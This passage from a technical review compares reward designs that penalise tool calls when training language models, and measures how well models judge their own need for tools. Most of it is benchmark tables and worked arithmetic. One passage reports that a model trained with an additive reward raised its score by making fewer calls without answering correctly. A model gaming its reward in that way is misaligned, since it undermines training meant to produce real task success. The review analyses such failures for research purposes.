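An all-right group doesn't prove that the calls in it were useless. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory and always right with one call. At a price of 0.05, a call has an expected reward of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for memory, so the break-even rule favours calling. But consider a group with two attempts of each kind:

| Result of the two attempts from memory | Probability | Advantage of each attempt with a call |
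|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | −1.00 |
| One right | 32% | +0.54 |
| Both wrong | 4% | +1.00 |

The average advantage of calling is about −0.43, so training pushes the model towards memory even though calling earns more reward. Lowering the penalty for each call barely helps, because the advantage stays at −1 in the 64% of groups where every answer is correct. Under an outcome-only reward, those groups would have had no effect on training.

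Larger groups reduce the distortion because they are more likely to contain a wrong answer. With four attempts of each kind, the average is still negative, about −0.18, but with eight of each it is slightly positive. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would also fix the direction.

Another option is to discard groups in which every attempt is right. Liu and colleagues do something similar to save computation, by skipping solved questions for a while. Combining this with a penalty for calls would protect useful calls on fairly easy questions, but would also discard most of the evidence about wasted calls on the easiest ones.

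### Comparing with the fewest calls so far

A fixed price treats a question that needs three searches like one that needs none. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, instead compare each attempt with the fewest calls that have led to a right answer on the same question. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the reward for a right answer by an efficiency factor. If the lowest count so far is $n$ and the attempt made $m$ calls, the GRPO version of the factor simplifies to

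$$\sin\frac{\pi m}{m+n} \quad (n > 0), \qquad \cos\frac{\pi m}{2m+c} \quad (n = 0)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls. The factor is 1 when $m = n$. If the lowest count is 2, a right answer with three calls earns 0.95 and one with four earns 0.87. A wrong answer earns 0 however few calls it made. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, and found that the model could raise its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

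PPO, the older training method, doesn't compare several attempts at one question within an update, so the PPO version uses the cosine for every question. Every call therefore lowers the reward, even a necessary one.

The table shows how OTC-PO changed the number of searches per question and the percentage of exact matches for two Qwen2.5 models. Each baseline was trained with Jin and colleagues' search method, using the same algorithm but no penalty for calls. HotpotQA questions combine facts from more than one document.

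| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, calls | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

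The 68.3% reduction for the larger model with PPO is the main result in the paper's second version, which reports different figures from the first. Only the smaller model with PPO clearly lost accuracy. The reward may not have caused the whole reduction, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count.

They left the prompt unchanged in their tests with a code interpreter. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model still solved 36.7% of AIME 2024 while its calls fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem. On AIME 2025, its score dropped from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved one fewer problem on each exam and made half as many calls.

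They also introduced tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's productivity rose from about 11 to 18 right answers per 100 calls, even though it solved fewer problems. The measure can rise without limit as calls approach zero, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also use the lowest number of calls that has led to a right answer, but with a steeper price. Half of their reward is an F1 score, which measures how well the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. If this score reaches 0.8, the other half of the reward is

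$$0.5\,e^{-0.75\max(0,\,m-n)}$$

Below 0.8, the model gets no reward for making fewer calls. The following table compares the reward for a perfect answer under the three designs when an earlier attempt has answered the question without a call. The OTC-PO column uses the search setting, with $c = 4$.

| Calls | Fixed price of 0.05 | OTC-PO | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
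| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Lan and colleagues' formula cuts the reward by more than a quarter for the first unnecessary call and by much less for each later one. Their seven-billion-parameter model was about as accurate on four sets of questions as ReSearch, a comparable model trained without a penalty for calls, but it made 39.6% fewer searches and took 48.6% less time to answer.

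### A reference that only tightens

The lowest count so far can only fall during training, and a lucky guess can lower it. Suppose a model guesses an obscure date correctly 5% of the time. Over 40 attempts without a search, it has an 87% chance of being right at least once. One correct guess sets the lowest count to zero, after which OTC-PO treats every search on this question as excess.

Searching can still earn more reward than guessing. If two searches make the model right 85% of the time, their expected reward is 0.85 × 0.71, or 0.60, compared with 0.05 for guessing. But the record no longer shows whether the model knows the answer to a question or guessed it correctly once. In the earlier example of five attempts, where the right answers used 0, 2, 2 and 4 calls, OTC-PO would give the right answer with four calls an advantage of −0.25.

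In Ye and colleagues' reimplementation, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of reward almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. The collapse happened again in a run of 1,000 steps, and the share of training questions the model solved fell with it. Models with four and nine billion parameters did not collapse, but the 27-billion-parameter model also had a higher learning rate, so its size may not be the reason.

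The falling success rate shows that the model stopped making some calls it needed, which the penalty for calling doesn't easily explain by itself. Training on easy questions probably made the model less likely to call tools in general. When every attempt at a question is correct, rescaling the rewards turns even a small penalty into a strong signal against calling, and this also affects harder questions because the model uses the same weights for them.

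Once calls are this rare, training can hardly bring them back, because few groups contain a call to learn from. The signal also disappears when every attempt in a group is correct and makes the same number of calls, whatever that number is, because the rewards are then equal.

A penalty introduced too early can start the same process. Suppose a model that is right 30% of the time from memory still searches poorly, so that one search raises its accuracy to only 33%. If a search reduces the reward by 13%, the average reward is 0.29 with searching and 0.30 from memory, so training discourages searching. With practice, the model might have reached 60% accuracy, for an average reward of 0.52 after the same deduction, but it stops searching before it gets that practice. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by adding their penalty after the model had learned to use the interpreter.

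### Charging only on easier questions

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) bases the penalty for tool calls on how difficult a question currently is for the model. It defines difficulty as the share of wrong answers in a group of attempts at the question, and penalizes calls only if that share is below 0.8. With 16 attempts, the penalty applies when at least four are right, so it also covers many questions that the model usually gets wrong.

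A right answer on such a question loses an amount proportional to

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{m_{\max}}\right)$$

where $m_{\max}$ is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of four, the first call accounts for 38% of the largest possible deduction and the fourth for only 8%. Fang and Sun chose this shape to encourage models to solve simple tasks without any call.

#### Keeping right answers ahead

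In their view, training should never discourage a right answer in a group that also contains wrong ones. They therefore compute two separate advantages, one from correctness ($A^{\text{acc}}$) and one from the deductions for calls ($A^{\text{eff}}$). For right answers, they add these together after limiting the second:

$$A = A^{\text{acc}} + 0.9\,\operatorname{clip}\left(A^{\text{eff}},\,-L,\,L\right), \qquad L = 0.99\,|A^{\text{acc}}| + 0.0001$$

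The clip function replaces any value beyond $-L$ or $L$ with the nearer limit. Wrong answers keep only $A^{\text{acc}}$.

In the group with one wrong answer and four right ones, each right answer has a correctness advantage of 0.5. After the adjustment, the right answer without calls has an advantage of 0.95 and the other three have about 0.05. The advantages of all the right answers stay positive, as intended, but the limit removes the difference in advantage between making two calls and making four.

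If every answer in a group is right, the correctness advantage is zero and the limit shrinks to 0.0001. The group then contributes at most 0.00009 in either direction, compared with 1.41 in the simple design. Fang and Sun thus keep all-right groups but give them almost no influence, which largely removes the distortion described above. Wang and colleagues treat such groups like any others, as do Ye and colleagues.

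Fang and Sun compared this method with ordinary GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models, after training both on examples of solutions with code. AMC 2023 is another American mathematics competition. The arrows run from GRPO to their method:

| Test | 3 billion, accuracy | 3 billion, calls | 7 billion, accuracy | 7 billion, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.3 → 29.2 | 2.52 → 1.63 | 33.8 → 37.1 | 2.02 → 1.45 |
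| AIME 2025 | 24.2 → 23.8 | 2.58 → 2.01 | 27.1 → 27.3 | 2.01 → 1.57 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.2 → 58.0 | 2.02 → 1.35 | 74.7 → 72.3 | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| Grade-school problems | 86.5 → 87.1 | 1.19 → 0.22 | 91.0 → 92.8 | 0.83 → 0.02 |

The models nearly stopped calling tools on grade-school problems but kept most of their calls on AIME. A well-chosen penalty should produce roughly this pattern, although both models lost a little over two points on AMC.

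The limit on the efficiency signal seems to matter. When Fang and Sun penalized calls on easier questions without it, training became unstable near step 1,100. That experiment used a smaller model and allowed one call per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 20.0% without the limit and 26.7% with it, a difference of only two problems, so the instability is the stronger evidence.

With search, the effect was much smaller. A three-billion-parameter model's searches per question fell from 1.00 to 0.95, while its average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest that training was too short for the penalty on calls to have its full effect, and that factual questions need outside help more often than mathematics does.

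#### An uneven comparison with OTC-PO

Fang and Sun also report that their method has more than 3.6 times the tool productivity of OTC-PO on AIME 2024. But their model could make only one call per problem, while the OTC-PO result comes from a model that could make three:

| Method | Maximum calls | Accuracy | Calls | Right answers per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price on calls | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 10.6 |
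| OTC-PO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 18.2 |
| No price on calls | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 29.7 |
| Fang and Sun | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 66.6 |

These results don't match the text's statement that all the methods had a maximum of one call. Even without a penalty for calls, lowering the maximum raises productivity from 10.6 to 29.7, well above OTC-PO's. The two rows with a maximum of one call give a fairer estimate of the penalty's effect, where it roughly doubles productivity.

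### Balancing completion and economy

When a task has several parts, the reward can reflect progress as well as the final result. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a way to break a question into sub-questions whose answers software can check. Its reward is modelled on the F1 score used in information retrieval, which combines recall (the share of relevant items that were retrieved) with precision (the share of retrieved items that were relevant). In this reward, recall stands for completing the task and precision for using few interactions.

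A simple reward of this kind shows how the balance works. Suppose a task has $n$ sub-questions, and the model solves $k$ of them with $c$ calls. Recall is then $k/n$ and precision is $k/c$. Each would behave badly as a reward by itself:

- **Recall alone** puts no price on calls. Solving four sub-questions out of four earns 1 whether it takes four calls or 40.
- **Precision alone** rewards stopping early. A model that solves one easy sub-question with one call earns 1, as much as a model that solves all four with four calls.
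- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to $2k/(n+c)$. Solving all four sub-questions earns 1 with four calls and 0.67 with eight. Solving only one with one call earns 0.4.

One more call raises this F1 reward on average if its chance of solving another sub-question is greater than

$$\frac{k}{n+c}$$

which is half of the current score. At the start this threshold is zero, so any call with some chance of success is worth making. After three calls have solved three of the four sub-questions, the threshold is 3/7, or 43%. The reward would then favour giving up on the last sub-question if one more call had only a 30% chance of solving it. That might be reasonable for a list of independent facts, but not if the final answer needs every part.

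This balance protects against a collapse to no calls, provided that sub-questions count as solved only when the model uses the tools. A model that makes no calls then gets no reward. But under this rule, the reward can't account for sub-questions the model could have answered from memory.

### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues designed their method, CARE-PO, to avoid references that tighten during training. In a single pass before training, another language model reduces a successful recorded attempt at each task to its essential steps and lists the pieces of evidence that the answer requires. The number of steps becomes the task's budget, which stays the same throughout training.

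The cost of an attempt, measured in budgets, is

$$u = \frac{m + d}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

where $m$ is the number of calls, $d$ is the number of exact repeats, $B$ is the budget and Cov is the share of the required evidence that turned up in the tools' results. Repeated calls therefore count twice, and missing evidence counts as spending. A right answer earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)$$

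The tanh function is a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1, so this reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer gets at most 0.45, as partial credit for evidence the model found, and zero if the model found none. A wrong answer therefore always scores lower than a right one, however few calls the model makes.

#### Effort tags

The number $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls as costs rise. It depends on a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort, so a user can choose between two settings of one trained model. A call costs 2.25 times as much with the low-effort tag as with the high-effort tag when the attempt is near its budget. For a budget of four calls, a right answer that found all the evidence earns:

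| Calls | Low effort | No tag | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A right answer without any calls earns only 1.00, because all the required evidence is missing. This removes the incentive to guess, but it also means that a model that knows the answer would earn more by confirming it with two calls than by giving it from memory. The method therefore teaches a model to research with few calls, but not to recognize when research is unnecessary. Cases where the model already knew the answer may have been rare in training, since the tasks all had budgets of three to five calls.

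#### Keeping calls in the group

Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful attempt to every group of eight rollouts. Suppose all eight make no calls and fail, so each earns 0. Without the recorded attempt, the group would contribute nothing to training. If the recorded attempt earns 0.55, each failure has an advantage of about −0.35, which discourages answering without calls, and the recorded attempt has an advantage of about +2.83, which encourages the successful path.

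The recorded attempts usually contain many unnecessary calls, so they tend to score below the model's own successful ones. When this happens, Ye and colleagues set the recorded attempts' advantage to zero, so that training doesn't make a successful path less likely. They also mix attempts with different effort tags in each group, which makes it less likely that all the attempts in a group have the same number of calls and the same reward.

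With these changes, none of their models collapsed. At the end of training, the models made no call in between 0.28% and 2.22% of attempts, depending on model size.

#### Results by model size

The table shows results on 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the percentage solved, then the average number of calls. For OTC-PO at 27 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues used a version saved before the collapse.

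| Method | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.5% / 8.27 | 40.2% / 8.26 | 51.3% / 10.66 |
| OTC-PO | 28.1% / 4.14 | 40.6% / 5.01 | 52.1% / 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% / 5.01 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 57.4% / 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% / 7.60 | 43.8% / 4.44 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

CARE-PO raised accuracy while cutting calls in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the nine-billion-parameter model with low effort, accuracy hardly changed and calls fell by 59%. The amount of text the model processed fell more, by 67%, because the result of each avoided call would have stayed in the context on later turns.

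The effort tags controlled the number of calls more reliably than they controlled accuracy. High effort solved more questions than low effort only at 9 billion parameters. The two settings tied at 4 billion, and low effort did better at 27 billion.

Prompting a model to limit its calls worked much less well than training it with a penalty for them. Putting a call budget in the prompt of the original nine-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy from 40.2% to 35.4% and slightly increased its calls. Before training, the low-effort tag reduced calls by 1.25 per question and accuracy by 3.2 points. After training, it reduced calls by 4.84 per question and accuracy by only 0.4 points.

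The results were less favourable on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two facts. With low effort, the four-billion-parameter model made 48% as many calls as before, the 27-billion model 35% and the nine-billion model 23%. The four-billion and 27-billion models kept their accuracy, but the nine-billion model became less accurate on all four sets, even with high effort. It had learned to save calls by training on 300 longer research tasks, and these questions needed most of the calls they used to take.

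### When a price removes waste

Penalizing calls works best when a model makes many calls that can't help. On GAIA, 15.6% of the original nine-billion-parameter model's attempts reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those attempts ended in a wrong answer. With CARE-PO and low effort, only 1.4% of attempts reached the limit, and this drop accounts for 58.5% of the reduction in calls. Stopping these repeated calls also gives the model a chance to answer, which helps explain how accuracy can rise as calls fall.

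Ye and colleagues had another language model label every removed call. Of these calls, 58% were repeats and another 20% returned nothing new, but 21% had been necessary, even though the penalty was designed to spare useful calls. The labels depend on the judging model, though a simple check for near-duplicates mostly matched its labels for repeats.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while a model gets worse on particular questions, so a stable average doesn't show that every removed search was useless. On Natural Questions, the seven-billion-parameter OTC-PO model trained with PPO was right and the baseline wrong on 6.5% of questions, while the reverse was true on 6.9%. Any two training runs would differ on some questions, so not all of these losses are due to fewer searches.

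The errors of Fang and Sun's models show more directly where useful calls disappeared. They looked at problems that only one of the two models got wrong and sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause of error | Grade-school, GRPO | Grade-school, with price | AIME, GRPO | AIME, with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have called the tool | 32.8% | 91.6% | 8.1% | 26.5% |
| Distracted by the tool's output | 9.2% | 1.1% | 57.7% | 38.2% |
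| Faulty reasoning | 58.0% | 7.4% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and the model trained with a penalty for calls made fewer errors on grade-school problems. Most of the calls that the penalty removed there had added nothing, though a few calculations still needed the interpreter. On AIME, missed calls became a larger share of the errors, but failed code also misled the model less often.

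Whether a useful call survives also depends on what else the model learns during training. Lan and colleagues tested this by combining their price with written advice. Every five training steps, a language model compared good and bad attempts and wrote down lessons, which went into the prompt along with an example of a successful attempt. They removed the advice after training. On HotpotQA, the results for a seven-billion-parameter model were:

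| Training | F1 score | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No price, no advice or example | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Price only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Price, advice and example | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The penalty for calls alone halved the number of searches and lowered the score by two points. Combined with advice and an example, it removed fewer searches and lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Differences this small on 1,000 questions could be partly chance, but the pattern makes sense. HotpotQA questions usually need facts from two documents, so a model that averages one search has probably skipped some searches it needed. A model that has learned to write better queries can search less because it gets more from each search.

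Penalizing calls is therefore safest when the model has already learned to use its tools, it often succeeds on the training questions with fewer calls, and a single lucky guess can't lower the reference number of calls. The training questions should also resemble the ones the model will face later. Even then, the reward only compares finished attempts. To choose well on a new question, the model has to judge, before calling a tool, whether its own answer is likely to be right.

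## How well models judge whether they need a tool

Even if the reward sets the right price on calls, a model can still call at the wrong times. The break-even rule compares the price with the true reliability gain, but a model facing a new question can only act on an estimate of that gain. It needn't work out a number. The estimate is whatever in the network makes a call more likely on one question than on another. With a hat marking estimated probabilities, the model in effect calls a tool when

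$$R\,(\hat p_{\text{tool}} - \hat p_{\text{mem}}) > \lambda\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{mem}})$$

Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer and loses 0.05 for each tool call. If it is right 97% of the time from memory and 99% with a tool, it should answer from memory. But if it acts as though its memory were right only 80% of the time, the tool appears to add 0.19, so the model calls it. A model can also make the opposite error: if it is right 40% of the time from memory and 85% with a tool, it should call the tool, but it won't if it acts as though its memory were right 90% of the time.

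Zeng and colleagues argue that models underestimate their memory and wrongly trust tools almost completely. The claim about trust is doubtful. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers by four models on four sets of problems. For every model and problem set, in at least 15% of the wrong answers, the tool had returned the right result but the model kept to its own faulty reasoning. So a model may call a tool too readily and then ignore the result.

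### Measuring overuse and underuse

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, turn overuse into a rate. Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions that a model gets right without tools, and $\beta$ the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it can. The overuse rate is

$$O = \alpha\beta$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without tools. When given tools, it calls them on 28 of those 70, so $\beta$ is 0.4 and the overuse rate is 28%.

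Qian and colleagues discuss underuse but give no formula for it. A matching rate would be the share of questions that the model answers wrongly from memory but would get right with a call. If the model in the example answers 12 of the other 30 questions from memory, gets them all wrong, and would have got nine of them right with a call, its underuse rate is 9%. Measuring this takes an extra run in which the model has to call the tool.

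They measured overuse in two open models on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, and on harder problems from a collection called MATH. Dividing each overuse rate by the model's accuracy without tools gives an approximate value of $\beta$:

| Test and model | Right without tools ($\alpha$) | Overuse rate | Calls on questions it could answer ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 66.2% | 80% |
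| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 50.6% | 30.3% | 60% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 35.6% | 67% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 17.3% | 12.5% | 72% |

On MATH, Mistral's overuse rate is almost a third of Llama's, but only because Mistral could answer far fewer questions without a tool. Of the questions each model could answer, Mistral called a tool on a slightly larger share. Comparing models therefore requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as well as their product.

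The overuse rate also counts lucky answers as knowledge. If a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 99% of the time with a tool, the break-even rule favours calling the tool unless the penalty for a call is very large. But a test that allows one attempt from memory per question would count about 60% of these calls as overuse.

Qian and colleagues also tested two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 GSM8K questions that needed no tools. Both had instructions to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still made 44 calls, mostly to save files, and AgentGPT made 16 calls to a code tool, some after it had already produced the answer. The systems took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT models alone.

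### Training on questions that only partly need tools

To reduce tool overuse, Qian and colleagues built training questions that combine steps a model can do from memory with steps that need a tool. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked the ones that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. The tools were a code interpreter, a search engine and a way to ask the user for missing details. The team then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models on these examples.

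Tool use fell by 24% and scores rose by 37% on average across the models and three kinds of task. On questions about changing facts, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell from 2.05 to 1.05 and its accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. On vague requests, where a good answer depends on the user's preferences, calls often rose. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 1.80 calls to 3.34, and its summaries covered 82% of what the users wanted, up from 59%. The training therefore reduced some kinds of underuse as well as overuse.

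The training may have taught the models habits more than judgement, though. Qian and colleagues kept only questions where some steps needed a tool and others didn't, so every training example contained at least one call. After training, all five models averaged between 1.00 and 1.05 calls on the questions about changing facts, which is about the right number, but a model that always searched once would get the same result. On GSM8K, Llama's overuse rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8%, but on MATH it fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%.

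All five models also learned from GPT-4o's decisions about which steps needed a tool, although a 70-billion-parameter model may easily do a calculation that a seven-billion-parameter model cannot. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the need for a tool as a fixed property of the question, and instead defines it by what each model can do.

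### Calls on simple and complex problems

Zeng and colleagues' split of GSM8K into simple and complex problems, described earlier, also depends on what each model can do alone. The table adds the average number of calls per problem, and the arrows run from accuracy without the interpreter to accuracy with it:

| Models | Simple, accuracy | Complex, accuracy | Simple, calls | Complex, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
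| Six leading models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Four trained with reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Six open models without that training | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The call counts are the best evidence here that models judge their need for a tool poorly. In all three groups, models made only about 10% more calls on problems they usually got wrong than on problems they usually got right.

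Individual models differ from these averages. SimpleTIR-7B gained seven points with the interpreter on simple problems, perhaps because its developers filtered out training attempts with steps that accomplished nothing. Two Llama models and ReTool-32B did worse with the interpreter even on complex problems. The smallest Llama's accuracy on those problems fell from 23.2% to 8.9%, so more calls would not have helped it.

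#### How sorting by score exaggerates the changes

Luck in the sorting attempts probably exaggerates the changes in accuracy, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set and attempts each one eight times. The problems it happens to solve four or more times will count as simple, and the rest as complex. In these attempts, the model will average 60.7% on the simple problems and 31.2% on the complex ones. If it then tries all of them again with a tool that makes no difference, it will score about 50% on both groups. The tool will appear to lower accuracy by 10.7 points on simple problems and raise it by 18.8 points on complex ones.

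Few GSM8K problems are this close to 50% for a strong model, so the real distortion is probably smaller. Zeng and colleagues don't mention it among the limitations of their work. They could have removed the distortion by running a new set of attempts without tools after the sorting.

Sorting problems into simple and complex groups can't explain the largest losses from using tools. On AIME problems that GPT-5.2 solved in 99.75% of attempts without tools, it scored 52.25% with them. The sorting doesn't create the small difference in call counts either, because those counts come from separate attempts, but it may hide part of a larger difference by putting some problems in the wrong group. On AIME, the leading models adjusted their tool use more, with 1.22 calls on simple problems and 1.81 on complex ones, though harder problems may just take more steps.

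Zeng and colleagues also report that when every available tool was irrelevant to the request, leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases and open models in 62.5%. The calls made in the other cases couldn't have helped, so a model could have avoided them without accurately judging its own memory.

### Measuring knowledge with 1,024 attempts

Zeng and colleagues' test with 1,024 attempts per problem also shows how a model's tool calls vary with how often it can answer correctly without tools. Using GSM8K and AIME problems, they measured the model's available knowledge as its share of correct answers without tools, and counted calls in separate attempts with tools. The standard error of the share of correct answers is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with up to 18 points for eight attempts.

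The number of tool calls stayed roughly constant as the models' knowledge rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they solved less than 20% of the time without tools. The models therefore overused tools on easy problems and probably underused them on hard ones, although a call helps on a hard problem only if the model can write useful code.

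In the earlier test, Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K problem and scored 97.6% with the interpreter. In a later comparison, it made 2.2 calls per GSM8K problem and scored 86.1%. These results are hard to reconcile, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference. A change in the prompt or software might have caused it. If so, the amount of overuse depends heavily on the set-up.

They also measured how much each model's 1,024 answers to a problem disagreed, using entropy:

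$$H = -\sum_y \hat p(y)\log_2 \hat p(y)$$

Here $\hat p(y)$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $y$. The entropy is zero if all the attempts agree and 2 bits if they split evenly among four answers. Entropy fell as accuracy rose, so a developer could often tell from a model's answers that it was unsure, even though the number of calls didn't reflect this.

### Preferring attempts with fewer calls

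Zeng and colleagues call the mismatch an "epistemic illusion" and tried to correct it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They built the pairs from GSM8K training problems, preferring correct solutions with very few tool calls, such as zero or one, over solutions with many.

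On a mixed set of GSM8K and AIME problems, Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer tool calls and its accuracy rose by about 1%, while ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer and its accuracy rose by about 3%. The knowledge level above which tools made Qwen3-8B less accurate rose from about 80% to about 95%.

The results on separate tests were less consistent:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, calls | ReTool-32B, accuracy | ReTool-32B, calls |
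|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% → 89.6% | 2.2 → 1.6 | 87.3% → 94.2% | 2.5 → 0.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% → 33.3% | 1.9 → 1.4 | 50.0% → 53.3% | 3.1 → 1.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 33.3% | 1.2 → 1.5 | 36.7% → 43.3% | 3.1 → 2.5 |

ReTool-32B improved on every test. Qwen3-8B lost ten points on AIME 2024, equivalent to three problems, and gained the equivalent of two on AIME 2025. Because the training pairs came from easy problems and favoured fewer calls, the model got little practice at recognising when it should call a tool. A general tendency to call tools less often would produce much of the same improvement on GSM8K.

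### Telling a model to use tools sparingly

An operator can also ask a model to call tools less often, without any training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 kinds of task in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. In some tasks, the need for a tool depends on the size of a calculation. In others, it depends on whether the model knows a fact or can follow a procedure without making a mistake. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions. For example, an easy factual question is about the capital of France, while a hard one is about an invented organisation that appears only in the tool's documents.

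They gave six Qwen3 and Llama models the same tasks with different instructions. With no instruction about when to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. The table gives the average change from this baseline, in percentage points of accuracy and in calls per task:

| Instruction | Easy, accuracy | Easy, calls | Hard, accuracy | Hard, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
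| Use tools only if necessary | −0.3 | −0.09 | −1.9 | −0.04 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −6.3 | −0.55 | −11.1 | −0.35 |
| Don't use tools | −18.1 | −0.72 | −41.4 | −0.69 |

Asking the models to make only necessary tool calls changed almost nothing, but asking them to be sparing removed many calls, including useful ones. For every 100 calls removed, the models gave about 11 fewer right answers on easy tasks and 32 fewer on hard ones.

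The averages hide large differences between models. When told to use tools sparingly, the three smallest Qwen models each lost 16 to 19 points of overall accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost less than one point, and both Llama models became slightly more accurate. The instruction is therefore risky for some models but may be an easy way to improve others. Training can also make models respond to such instructions more selectively, as it did with the effort tags in CARE-PO.

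Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls while its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%. But Llama-3.3-70B stopped calling tools, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid request.

### What hidden states reveal

Sun and colleagues then looked inside the models for information about whether a task needs a tool. As a network reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and used them to train a simple classifier called a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the task needs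 a tool.

To label the training tasks, the researchers ran each model on 900 tasks without tools and counted a task as needing a tool if that model got it wrong. They then tested the probes on the other 2,250 tasks using AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher probability to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. The probes for the two Llama models, which could no longer call tools when told to reason first, scored 0.93 and 0.94.

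Labelling tasks by each model's own results matters because a task classed as easy may still be hard for a particular model. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B got only 37% of the easy tasks right, so many of the 864 calls it made on 750 easy tasks were probably useful.

#### Steering the model with the probe

Sun and colleagues use the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which their software writes. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the software writes that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, it writes that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. Reading the hidden states adds less than a millisecond, and raising the threshold makes tool calls less frequent.

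With the probe's threshold set at 0.5, tool calls fell by an average of 0.48 per task and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly had removed about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe's advantage was greatest on hard tasks, where it removed fewer calls and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

The method's results varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B often did not follow the added sentence and lost almost ten points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained five. On tasks that need three calls in a row, the probe could also correct underuse of tools. With the best threshold for each model, Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more calls and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%, while Llama-3.3-70B made 82% more calls and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

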